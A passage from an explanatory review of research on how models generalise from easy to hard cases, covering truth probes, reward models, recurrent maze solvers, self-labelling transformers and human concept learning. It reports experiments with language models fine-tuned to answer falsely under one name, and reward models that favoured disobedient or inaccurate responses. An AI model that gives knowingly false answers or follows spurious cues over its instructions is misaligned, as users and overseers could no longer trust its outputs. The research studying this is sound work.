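They also tested claims that have no agreed answer. Using the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions a high truth score, incorrect ones a low score, and opinions something in between. The measure of success was

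relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

where "all scores" is an equal mixture of maths and opinion scores. It approaches 100% if the opinions all receive the same middling score, and is 50% if opinion scores are spread exactly like maths scores. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but none of those under test reached 60%. If the two groups have the same average, a figure of 60% means that the opinion scores vary two-thirds as much as the maths scores.

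The model could support a better result, because a comparison probe did well after training on maths solutions with their correct labels and on opinions with a target halfway between true and false. Every number comparison is either true or false, so a probe trained on them gets no information about what to do with a claim that is neither.

These results may not hold in other settings. The researchers did no fine-tuning and tested no weak-to-strong methods, and the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. They acknowledge that a mixture of word problems and political opinions is unrealistic, and some methods distinguished the two simply by where they came from. Comparing numbers differs from judging news comments in subject as well as difficulty, although adding more easy sets made little difference in preliminary tests on the word problems.

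The choice of layer may matter too. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a probe uses the activations from one of them. The researchers used the layer that worked best for contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no labels and looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores. That layer may not be the best one for a probe trained on easy labels.

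### Models that answer as Alice or as Bob

An earlier experiment shows how much the layer can matter, and its results are more favourable overall. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to give false answers in a known way. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it contains the name Bob. Under Bob's rule for addition, a sum counts as true only if its first digit is one too high, as in 27 + 45 = 82. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model follows Bob's rule by answering whether it is in the eastern hemisphere. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve question sets, producing 96 quirky models.

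Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice's name in the prompt, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's name. Under Alice's name, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the training examples fit both a rule that picks the correct answer and a rule that predicts the model's answer. The two rules give different answers under Bob's name. Each set of questions had its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city.

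Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best type of probe scored 0.79. For comparison, a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap. When the test changed only the name and kept the full range of difficulty, the best type recovered 89%.

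So the probes mostly tracked the truth even though their training examples fitted the other rule equally well. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on recurrent networks, a different family of language models, and probes trained on easy questions scored above 0.70 on Bob's hard questions. But results varied by task in the original experiment, where the best type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on the sentiment of reviews but only 40% on science questions.

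Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe performs almost as well on its training distribution as at the best layer. This criterion needs no labels for hard questions or for Bob's contexts. The researchers chose this inductive bias by hand, and among probes that fit the training data about equally well, it favoured those that tracked the truth.

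The set-up may make the method look more effective than it would be elsewhere. Fine-tuning rewarded correct answers under Alice's name, which strongly encouraged each model to represent the truth clearly, and Bob's errors followed a single simple rule. Human labellers make many kinds of mistakes, and a model that learned from them might separate truth from common belief less clearly.

### Reward models and 69 changes of task

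*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fine-tuned model picks up the intended concept, which neither of the experiments above did. It used reward models built from LLaMA-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Each reward model learned from one set of instructions to pick the response that follows the instruction better, and was then tested on a different set. The paper used 69 such pairs of training and test sets.

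The models often performed well even when the test questions were very different from the training questions. After training on easy Raven's matrices (puzzles about completing a visual pattern), a reward model scored 75% on much harder ones, where guessing would give 50%. Training on Python programming problems gave 84% accuracy on questions about US history.

Other test sets separated following instructions from the features that usually accompany it, and the models often failed on these. They preferred openly disobedient responses when the prompt offered \$100 for disobeying. They favoured accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and they imitated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes came from learning features that accompany instruction-following in the training sets, not from learning to judge whether a response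 follows an instruction.

Lack of ability to judge these cases explains few of the models' failures, although a defender of the elicitation hypothesis could appeal to it. To check this, Clymer and colleagues tuned models on up to 650 examples from the test task, or from a version of it without the misleading cues. Accuracy was then close to perfect on most tasks, and it had almost no correlation with how well the models generalised. However, as Clymer and colleagues point out, training on the test task may have taught the models something new.

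Fitting the training examples better didn't help either. Clymer and colleagues selected 15 difficult changes of task as a benchmark and compared several training methods on them. One was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning closely related to the QLoRA that Hase and colleagues used. Another, called mass mean shift, takes the difference between the model's average activations for good and bad responses. LoRA scored 94% and mass mean shift 86% when training and test cases came from the same set. Across the changes of task, mass mean shift did better. Its gain over the untrained model was 12% of what the model was capable of, compared with 4% for LoRA. The maximum possible gain was about 48%.

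Even mass mean shift did no better than guessing, or barely better, on 6 of the benchmark's 15 changes. The benchmark contains only changes that ordinary fine-tuning had handled badly, so this isn't an estimate of how often transfer fails in general. But two of the 15 simply go from easy cases to hard ones, one in programming and one in general instructions, so the six changes of difficulty in the full collection didn't all go as well as the visual puzzles.

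The tuned models' accuracy on a new task was closely related (r = 0.7) to that of an untuned model that picks whichever response it finds more probable as text. The tuned models agreed with this policy on 70% of the test examples, but were right on only 66%. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, are more salient, so models learn them over other features that fit the training examples equally well. They call their evidence for this weak. If the models had picked up text probability as a cue from the training examples, they should have relied on it more where it worked better in training, but this relationship was slight (r = 0.2).

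Larger models generalised better across large changes of task that kept instruction-following together with what usually accompanies it, but on average they did no better on changes that separated the two.

### Whether pretraining favours the intended concept

The natural reply to the underdetermination argument is that pretraining should make the intended concept the likely one from the start. Truth, addition and harmlessness come up constantly in the training text, while the strange alternatives that also fit the easy examples hardly ever do. In the Bayesian terms of the carrying example, easy examples don't change the odds between these rules, but pretraining may already have made the odds strongly favour the intended one.

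Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, provide striking evidence for this reply, because their method uses no labels at all. The model labels a set of examples itself, and a search procedure looks for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels express a single concept. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true. The constant α sets the balance between them. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it.

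A set of paired comparisons would be just as consistent if every label were reversed, so only the model's prior about the concept counts against the reversed version. The method is therefore close to a pure test of which concepts a pretrained model favours.

| Task | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
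| Solutions to GSM8K problems | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | One person's judgement | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The first and third rows directly concern the difference between truth and what labellers would say. The misconceptions set, TruthfulQA, contains questions on which popular belief is often wrong, yet the model's own labels were nearly as useful as correct ones. On the blog posts, Wen and colleagues estimate that human judges are right only 60% of the time, so a model that imitated them would have scored far lower than this one did. Wen and colleagues couldn't examine the pretraining text of the Llama models they used, so it may have included some of the test material, but the untrained models scored close to chance on several of these tasks.

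Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentions the sun, and counted that one as better. The model had to pick the better poem without being told about this preference, and using its own labels it did no better than guessing. No method could have discovered such an arbitrary rule without labels, but the failure confirms that the earlier successes came from finding concepts already salient to the model, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who wants poems about the sun has to supply examples, and this brings back the original difficulty, because a few such poems also fit a preference for summer or daylight.

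These results support one half of the underdetermination argument. If a model can settle on truth without labels, then the generalisation that seemed to come from easy labels comes from its inductive bias. The results count against the pessimistic half, because on these tasks the bias led the model to the right concept. But these may be favourable datasets, in which nothing is more salient than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy by having the model repeatedly relabel its own examples. On the political statements, this method followed political leaning, as nearly all the others did. On the news comments, it was the only method that followed the concept named in the prompt.

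A few predictable labelling errors could also undo a strong initial preference for truth. Suppose pretraining makes truth 99 times as likely as imitation of the labellers, and then one label is wrong. If the imitating rule predicts that mistake with certainty and the truthful rule gives it a probability of 1%, the odds fall by a factor of 100, to roughly even. A real model would be less sure of its labellers' mistakes, so it might take a few errors to have the same effect. Hase's preference for clean labels on easy questions therefore makes sense on this view too.

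It is also unclear how far the method of Wen and colleagues extends. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* notes that nobody knows whether consistency within any fixed number of questions is enough to make a model's answers consistent overall. It also asks whether the method could correct an already misaligned model. In such a model, the concept that makes the labels most predictable might be the wrong one.

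### Breaking the tie

A trainer who suspects that two rules fit the easy examples can add cases on which they disagree, and these cases needn't be hard. A coin slightly short of the end of the level is no harder to reach than one at the end. To separate truth from deference to experts, a trainer could show the model a professor's wrong answer to a single-digit sum and label it false. The method works only against rival rules that someone has thought of, and the human simulator is particularly difficult to exclude. If the trainers bring in better-informed labellers to catch its mistakes, a reporter that predicts what those labellers would say will also fit the new examples.

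The alternative is to change which solutions training favours. A human simulator's answers depend only on what a person could see, so one proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discusses proposals for the vault problem, gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any course of events that fits the video. Its answers would then vary as required without being any more honest. Where simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler than translating, so a preference for simple reporters doesn't exclude it. Other proposals change the objective itself. In imitative generalisation, for example, people judge the hard cases using notes that training has optimised on the easy ones.

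Both remedies would be easier to apply if researchers could tell in advance which rule a model will learn. At present the view is better at explaining failures than at predicting them. Researchers can attribute any failure or success to the model's inductive bias, and AISI complains that most explanations of how language models fail on unfamiliar inputs are invented after the fact. Clymer and colleagues took a step towards prediction when they found that a tuned model's accuracy on a new task correlates with the untrained model's. But measuring the untrained model's accuracy requires correct labels for the new task, which nobody has for the hardest cases.

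## The view that hard cases have to be reached in steps

Most experiments on the first two views test a single leap from easy cases to hard ones. On the third view, a learner can often avoid that leap by moving up in steps. If mastering two-digit sums makes three-digit sums learnable, mastering those makes four-digit sums learnable, and so on, the learner can work its way up to a hundred digits. The steps can also happen within a single answer, when a learner uses more computation on a harder case, as a person takes longer on a larger maze.

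Hard cases do not strictly have to be reached in steps. Llama-2-70b did better on college questions after being given third-grade ones, with nothing in between. It is still unclear whether steps can reach hard cases that can't be reached by going straight from easy ones, and what conditions the steps need to work.

In machine learning, a curriculum is an ordering of training cases, usually from easy to hard. The usual reference is a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, from which Chang and Bisk take their measure of difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, cite later theoretical work in which classifiers generalise better if they train on easy examples before hard ones. A traditional curriculum includes correct answers at every level, but the three methods below have them only for the easy levels, and each uses a different substitute for the rest.

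### Running the same computation for longer

An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it does no more work on a hard problem than on an easy one of the same size. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, used recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers again and again:

answer = h(r(r(…r(p(x))…)))

Here p turns the problem x into internal numbers, r is the repeated block, and h produces an answer. After training, the researchers can repeat r more times without adding parameters.

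In one task, the networks trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares and were then tested on mazes of 13×13. A solution counted only if it marked exactly the shortest path. With the 20 repetitions used in training, the networks solved about half of the larger mazes, and with five more they solved over 70%. In another task, the networks had to determine, at each position in a string of 0s and 1s, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. After training on 32-bit strings, recurrent networks with extra repetitions got more than 90% of longer strings right. Non-recurrent networks with up to 528 layers also learned the 32-bit strings well, but the best of them got only 53% of 40-bit strings and 27% of 44-bit strings right.

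None of these networks had any pretraining, so elicitation can't explain the result. It fits the second view better. The short strings were consistent with more than one rule for the long ones, and the repeated block, an inductive bias that the researchers had built in, favoured a rule that extends to them.

More repetitions did not always help. In one maze that Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate, the network found the right path, kept it for two repetitions and then changed a few squares. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this kind of deterioration overthinking. On 512-bit strings, which need many repetitions, the earlier design did not solve any of the problems.

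They made two changes. The first, which they call recall, feeds the original problem back into the block at every repetition, so that the network can't lose it. The second is progressive training, in which the network runs for a random number of repetitions and is then trained to improve on that partial solution over a further random number. This discourages behaviour that works only at, say, the fifth repetition.

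With both recall and progressive training, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of the 512-bit ones, and networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Maze networks with recall but no progressive training solved 83%, and those without recall failed. At 201×201, the full method solved 74 of 100 mazes, and its solutions to another 20 had a single wrong pixel. One 801×801 maze took 20,000 repetitions.

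The best evidence that these networks had learned a procedure comes from Bansal and colleagues, who took the internal numbers from a network that had spent 50 repetitions on one maze and combined them with a different maze. The networks with recall recovered and solved the new maze. They also recovered after the researchers set all the internal numbers to zero.

These networks went from 9×9 to 59×59 mazes without training on any size in between, so all the steps took place inside the computation. It is less clear how reliably this works. Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, trained networks with recall on 9×9 mazes and tested them at 31×31. Standard training gave an average of 73.9%, but one run solved nearly every maze while another reached only about 48%. Adding progressive training raised the average to only 75.0%, well short of what Bansal and colleagues reported for much larger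 mazes.

Their own method, DART, brought it to 99.9%. DART blurs each correct answer slightly, so that the network no longer has to match one exact set of output numbers. It also trains a second network, the critic, to tell the blurred answers from the first network's attempts, and rewards the first network for attempts the critic scores highly.

The networks did less well on puzzles that require a search. In chess, accuracy with standard training peaked at 80.8% after 30 repetitions and fell to 0.9% by the fiftieth. With progressive training it finished at 83.5%, but with DART alone it fell to 11.1%. In Sudoku, a different kind of recurrent network was trained on grids with 20% of the cells hidden and solved about 32% of grids with half hidden. Doubling the depth of the computation added only 0.3 percentage points, while DART raised the score to about 38%. Tran and colleagues point out that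 such networks have no explicit way to check a partial answer or go back and try another. More repetitions help when a task only requires continuing the same procedure, as in following corridors, but they don't fix a poor search method.

### Learning from one's own answers

In Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, the steps are in the training. The main experiments used a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 14 million parameters and no pretraining. For addition, the procedure ran as follows:

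1. Train the model on two million correctly labelled sums of up to 16 digits.
2. Give it 50,000 sums with one more digit and record its answers.
3. Train it further on the original sums and its own answers together, drawing half of the examples from the newest batch.
4. Add another digit and repeat.

The method relies on a small leap. A model that has mastered 16-digit sums usually gets most 17-digit sums right, so its own answers can serve as labels. In this version of the task, the digits of every number were in reverse order, which lets the model write the units first and carry as it goes, as people do on paper. Lee and colleagues report these results:

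| Task | Correct labels up to | Accurate up to | Filter on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | 120 digits | None |
| Addition, normal order | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and voting |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Voting |

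The filters matter because the model's errors in one round become training data for the next. Suppose 1% of the remaining correct answers went wrong in each round and were never corrected. After 20 rounds, 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, would still be correct. Going from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds, which would leave only 0.99⁸⁴, or about 43%. To finish at 99%, the loss would have to be roughly 0.01% per round, which suggests how accurate the model must have been on reversed addition to manage without a filter.

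In practice the losses can also grow. Lee and colleagues describe an error avalanche, in which a model trained on a batch with more mistakes labels the next batch even worse. Without a filter, accuracy on addition with digits in the normal order collapsed this way after a few rounds. In multiplication, accuracy on pairs of six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven unfiltered rounds.

One filter uses answer length. On problems harder than those in training, the model's wrong answers were often too short because it had dropped digits or skipped steps, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. This was enough to keep ordinary addition above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

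The other is a vote among models. For multiplication, they trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. When multiplying five-digit numbers by six-digit ones, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. In the mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checked whether every move was legal and the path ended in the right place.

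Lee and colleagues tested how much error the process can tolerate by inserting wrong answers after the fifth and twentieth rounds. Answers with dropped digits or digits off by one, like the model's own mistakes, did more damage than random numbers. Burns and colleagues similarly found that errors that a student model can predict harm its performance most. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. It didn't correct its old mistakes, though, and its accuracy on sums it had once mislabelled fell with further training.

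A vote removes only mistakes that differ from model to model. Lee's models had seen carrying from the start. If their first sums had contained no carries, all five might have learned to drop the carry, agreed that 27 + 45 is 62, and used that answer to train the next round. Self-labelling extends whichever rule the learner begins with, so the difficulty raised by the second view still applies at the first step.

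The steps also have to be the right size. Going straight from five-digit to six-digit multiplication gave poor results, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one of the two numbers at a time. Without written-out intermediate steps, the model couldn't solve even slightly longer problems, so the method had nothing to build on.

Larger steps became possible later in training. Lee and colleagues reached ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds, instead of the original schedule's 41, by adding several lengths at once. But they chose the lengths by checking the model's accuracy against correct answers, which nobody would have for a new problem. Pretrained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters extended reversed addition faster than the small model did, so this method may work best where the elicitation hypothesis also predicts success.

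### Judging answers that are too hard to write

Sun and colleagues start from the observation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding the shortest path through a maze may take a long search, but checking a proposed path only requires looking at each move in turn. A long proof is similar if each line follows from the last by a familiar rule. An evaluator that has learned to recognise valid steps in easy solutions might therefore be able to check a hard solution that it could never have found.

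They tested this on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The models could learn from solutions at levels 1 to 3 but had only the questions at levels 4 and 5. The generator, which writes solutions, and the evaluator, a reward model, were both versions of Llemma, an open mathematical language model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The evaluators learned to judge individual steps, the final answer, or both.

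An evaluator can help without further training of the generator. The generator writes many solutions to a problem, the evaluator scores them, and the final answer with the highest total score is chosen. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on 500 test problems from all five levels. Without an evaluator, a model of that size trained on easy solutions scored at most 46.0% when the most common answer among 256 attempts was used. Sun and colleagues report that the evaluator's advantage over choosing the most common answer was larger on harder problems.

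The evaluator can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, including on hard questions for which the researchers provide no answer. The next table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on level 4 and 5 problems alone. PRM800K and MetaMath are collections of worked solutions, and the reinforcement learning used PPO, a common algorithm.

| Training | Accuracy with PRM800K | Accuracy with MetaMath |
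|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on easy questions with known answers | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all questions with the evaluator's scores | 14.9% | 16.0% |

These gains are small. The percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems, so the full method solved seven more than fine-tuning alone in one case and three more in the other. It solved two more than reinforcement learning on easy questions in each case. Another algorithm did worse with the evaluator's scores on all questions (10.7%) than fine-tuning alone (14.9%).

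Sun and colleagues emphasise that their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% across all levels, slightly above the 33.0% of the best earlier model trained with reinforcement learning on every level. But much of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. The results from choosing among finished solutions are better evidence that the ability to judge solutions transfers from easy problems to hard ones.

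Choosing among several attempts helped with programming too. An evaluator trained on introductory exercises picked the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely to 10.7%, from 3.3% with a single attempt. The number of competition problems solved rose from none to three out of 100.

An evaluator can help a generator only so far. It can't select a correct solution that the generator never writes. Because it has learned from easy cases only, it may also have picked up something that merely accompanies good reasoning in those cases, as the reward models of Clymer and colleagues did with instruction-following. A hard problem may need a kind of step that no easy solution contains, and then the evaluator itself has to generalise to a kind of step it hasn't seen.

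Part of this result could also support the first view. Models fine-tuned on MetaMath solutions from all five levels scored 13.7% on hard problems, slightly below the 14.9% from easy solutions alone. In that comparison, adding hard solutions brought no improvement, so there was no gap for easy training to close. Sun and colleagues chose not to report how much of the gap easy training recovered, partly because models trained on easy problems sometimes did better than models trained on everything.

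### Making difficulty part of the problem

Chang and Bisk argue that researchers often blame a model for failing on hard cases when they have given it the wrong kind of problem. A learner that receives a single easy dataset and must produce one fixed rule can succeed only if the data determine a rule that holds at every level. They propose giving the learner an ordered series of datasets instead, so it can learn from how each level changes into the next.

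The series obeys Peano's axioms, which define the whole numbers. It has one easiest domain, no two domains have the same successor, and none leads back to the easiest. Repeating the step from one domain to the next reaches every domain in the series. This last condition rules out arbitrary, unexpected domains. Repeating the step can lead from one-digit sums to two-digit sums and so on, but never from mazes to writing poems.

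Two further requirements prevent people from simply declaring some datasets harder than others. First, the entropy of the domains, which measures how unpredictable their cases are, must increase with each level. Random strings of n decimal digits have an entropy of n × log₂10 bits, or about 3.3 bits per digit. Second, the complexity of the operation that produces the next level must eventually become constant. However, entropy is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Sums chosen for their very long carries are less varied than random sums of the same length, so they have lower entropy, yet they are the ones on which the Neural GPU networks typically failed.

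An ordinary learner now produces one model for each level up to k. A second learner studies both the datasets and these models, and looks for a model successor, a function that turns the model for any level into a model for the next. Chang and Bisk compare this to the way children learn to count up to about four as separate facts before they grasp the general rule. They score the result by its degradation on the levels above k:

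degradation = Σ ωₘ × expected error at level m, for m = k+1, k+2, …

Suppose the weights ωₘ, which add up to 1, are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the model for level k, used unchanged, errs on 10% of cases one level up, 50% two levels up and 100% beyond that. Its degradation is 0.05 + 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.425. If a model successor kept the error at 10% on every level, the degradation would be 0.1. The second learner succeeds if, with high probability, it reduces degradation by at least a set amount.

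In these terms, the model successor for the recurrent networks is simply to run the same block for longer. For Lee and colleagues, it is a round of labelling and retraining. People designed both of these successors, whereas Chang and Bisk want the learner to infer the successor itself. They describe that kind of learning as unexplored, so the framework clarifies what a solution would be but does not show that one exists.

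### Concepts without a ladder

The main objection to the third view is that it requires a way to tell which cases are slightly harder than the last ones, and a way to stop wrong answers from becoming the basis of the next step. Problems are easy to order by number of digits or maze size, and maze solutions are also easy to check. Some reinforcement learning experiments create a series of harder problems by combining simple ones, but that requires skills that combine in a known way.

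The objection applies most directly to self-labelling. Lee and colleagues partly accept it, and write that nobody has settled how to define difficulty in real-world mathematics and language, and that problems too far above the model's level ruin the labels. They add that someone has to supply suitable problems for every round, because their method produces answers but not questions. However, they found that the schedule can be looser as training goes on and when the model is pretrained.

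The other two methods have fewer requirements. A recurrent network that settles on an answer needs no labels or checks between the small maze and the large one, but its designers must expect one repeated procedure to solve both. An evaluator needs only a division of problems into easy and hard, but it does the checking itself, and nobody can confirm its judgement on the hardest problems.

Even where a difficulty ranking exists, it may not match what is hard for the learner. Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked chess puzzles by how well human players did on them, and extra repetitions helped less with these puzzles than with strings or mazes. They suspect the ratings may be a weak guide to how much computation a puzzle needs. Ranking by school grade raises the same doubt, since Kordi and colleagues found that grade is a poor guide to what is hard for language models.

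Toxicity has no countable steps of difficulty between an obvious insult and a sarcastic remark, and no program can verify whether the remark is toxic. One could rank comments by how often people disagree about them. But the most disputed comments have no agreed answer for a vote among models to find, and if five models agree, they may only share a bias.

Recent work offers little help with such concepts. Lee and colleagues tested arithmetic, strings and mazes, and recommend moving on to problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify. Tran and colleagues tested mazes, chess and Sudoku, and suggest adding a curriculum, verification or search. Chang and Bisk's framework excludes continuous domains and any series in which the steps never become regular. For such series, they recommend lifelong learning, in which a model keeps adapting as new data arrive. But this requires labelled data from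 each new level, and people can't provide labels for the hardest cases.

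## The view that training should copy how people learn concepts

People learn to recognise rudeness, unfairness and weak arguments even though nobody ranks the cases by difficulty for them and no program checks their answers. On the fourth view, this is a reason for training to copy how people learn concepts. The strength of that reason depends on what people do when the cases get harder and how often they get them right.

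Psychologists have proposed two main ways that people deal with a new case. They may apply a rule, such as "a sandwich is food flattened between two pieces of bread", or compare the case with ones they have seen before. According to Wu and colleagues, the leading theories now combine the two. Similarity is easy to judge but becomes a poor guide as cases get less familiar. A rule applies however unfamiliar the case is, and it can be combined with other rules, but the learner has to find it among endless possible rules.

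People sometimes find the right rule from very few examples. One explanation is that they treat the examples as a sample of what the concept covers. Suppose a child hears the word "sandwich" used for n foods and is considering two meanings. The narrow one covers 10 of the foods she knows, and the broad one covers the same 10 and 10 more. If the examples are a random draw from whatever the word covers, each of the first 10 foods has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the narrow meaning and a 1 in 20 chance under the broad one. When every example fits the narrow meaning,

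P(narrow | examples) / P(broad | examples) = 2ⁿ × P(narrow) / P(broad)

and five examples shift the odds towards the narrow meaning by a factor of 32. Wu and colleagues call this preference for the more specific hypothesis the Bayesian size principle. It explains how a few examples can be enough, but it also implies that a long run of easy examples can make a learner less willing to apply the concept to hard ones. (The carry-free sums were not a random draw, so they didn't shift the odds in this way.)

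### Reusing a simple rule inside a complex one

A learner can make a complex rule easier to find by first learning part of it. The best-known version of this idea in developmental psychology comes from Carey's *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011). She argues that children start with some innate concepts as well as their senses, and sometimes build a more powerful system of concepts than the one they started with. She calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

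The usual example is number. A child learns the first few numbers as separate facts, and can recite many more number words that she doesn't yet understand. Eventually she notices that moving one word along the list matches adding one thing to a set, which gives her a meaning for every later word. A common objection is that this account is circular, because noticing the pattern requires already having the idea of "one more".

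Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested a more modest kind of bootstrapping in adults. Participants watched a "magic egg", which had some stripes and spots, touch a stick made of segments and change its length. They had to work out how. The intended rule was

new length = stripes × old length − spots

Each participant saw six examples in two batches of three. After each batch they wrote down their best guess and predicted the result for eight new pairs of eggs and sticks. One group first saw three examples that involved only stripes, which made it fairly easy to discover the multiplication, and then three that also involved spots. Another group saw the same two batches in the opposite order. The first experiment had 165 participants. A second, with another 165, swapped the roles of stripes and spots. The figures here combine both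 experiments.

When people saw the simple batch first, 44.7% of their final predictions matched the intended rule, compared with 22.6% when they saw it second. Random guessing would give 5.9%. The difference was larger when people had to state the rule: 37.8% of the first group could do so, compared with 6% of the second. Both groups had seen the same six examples by then, and all six were still on the screen, so a difference in evidence can't explain the result.

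People's conclusions from the first batch mattered a great deal. Of those who worked out that one feature multiplies, 79% went on to find the full rule. In the group that started with the complex batch, 89% began with a complicated guess, such as one rule for eggs with more stripes than spots and another for eggs with fewer. Half of these people kept their guess or made it more complicated after seeing the simple examples.

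Zhao and colleagues explain this with a model that keeps a library of pieces for building rules. It starts with ten: the numbers of stripes, spots and segments, the numbers 0 to 3, and the operations of adding, subtracting and multiplying. When a combination fits the examples, the model can store it and use it later as a single piece. If we simplify by treating every piece as equally likely at each choice, the chance of assembling the intended five-piece rule is 1 in 10⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Once "stripes × old length" is stored as an eleventh piece, the rule needs only three pieces and the chance rises to 1 in 11³, or about 1 in 1,300.

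A third order of examples tested whether people really do reuse what they have stored. These participants first learned that stripes multiply, then saw only eggs with a single stripe. Two equally complex rules now fitted everything they had seen:

- stripes × old length − spots
- stripes × (old length − spots)

About a quarter of this group stated the first rule, which keeps the stored piece intact, and only one person stated the second. However, two further experiments, with 120 people each, suggest that reuse is only part of the explanation. Some participants learned about the spots first, which should have made "old length − spots" the stored piece and led them naturally to the second rule. They favoured the first rule less than the first group did, but only five of them stated the second. People apparently also prefer to add or subtract a separate quantity at the end, whatever they learned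 first.

This evidence supports a weaker claim than Carey's. Every participant could already multiply and subtract, so each could have understood the intended rule from the start, and the difficulty was finding it. The children Carey describes end up with a concept they could not previously have expressed. An easy case that helps people find a rule sooner may not help a learner who lacks one of the concepts the rule requires.

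People also differ in how well they search. In Rule, Campero and colleagues' *Concept Learning as Program Learning*, 149 adults played a game in which a machine took in a list of numbered packages and returned another list. The machine used 12 hidden rules, such as adding up the numbers, sorting them or removing duplicates. Each person was tested on five of the rules and made ten predictions about each, seeing the correct output every time. People's last five predictions were considerably more accurate than their first five. But their average scores on the two sets of five were closely correlated (r = 0.80), so those who did well early generally stayed ahead.

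Rule and colleagues model this kind of learning as writing a small program out of functions the learner already has. Participants tended to do better on rules that used familiar arithmetic than on those that required looking up a position in the list. The hardest rule was counting how many 3s the list contained, which takes only one line as a program, so a short description doesn't always make a rule easy for people to discover. Rule and colleagues also used their model to predict that learners in a second experiment would do better with a curriculum than with the concepts in random order.

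### Comparing close cases before distant ones

Storing a simple rule helps only if the learner can see what the simple cases have in common. Young children often can't see it when the common feature is a relation. They tend to match things first by overall appearance or by the objects in them, and only later by relations alone. Gentner et al. (1995) describe a long disagreement about whether this shift comes from maturation or from learning. In their account, people compare two things by lining up their parts. This is easy when the things are similar, and it makes the relation they share easier to see.

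In *Comparison and Categorization in the Development of Relational Similarity*, Kotovsky and Gentner (1996) tested this with pictures of simple shapes. A child might see a sample row of a small, a large and a small circle, and have to choose which of two other rows went with it. One choice was also symmetrical, while the other had its matching shapes side by side and the odd one at the end. In the easy sets, the shapes varied in size in both the sample and the correct choice. In the hard sets, they varied in size in the sample but in shade in the correct choice, so only the symmetry matched.

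The hard sets often puzzled the children. Kandaswamy, Forbus and Gentner quote one who said of a lopsided row, "The other one has two twins and a daddy on the side." In the training study, Kotovsky and Gentner compared four-year-olds who worked through eight easy sets and then eight hard ones with a control group. Practice at lining up the easy sets helped the children see the symmetry in the hard ones. They can't have matured much in one session, so at least part of the shift towards relations must come from learning.

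Comparing similar things helps a child to look past appearances. Namy, Gentner and Clepper call this effect paradoxical in *How Close Is Too Close?* and ask whether things can be so alike that comparing them no longer helps.

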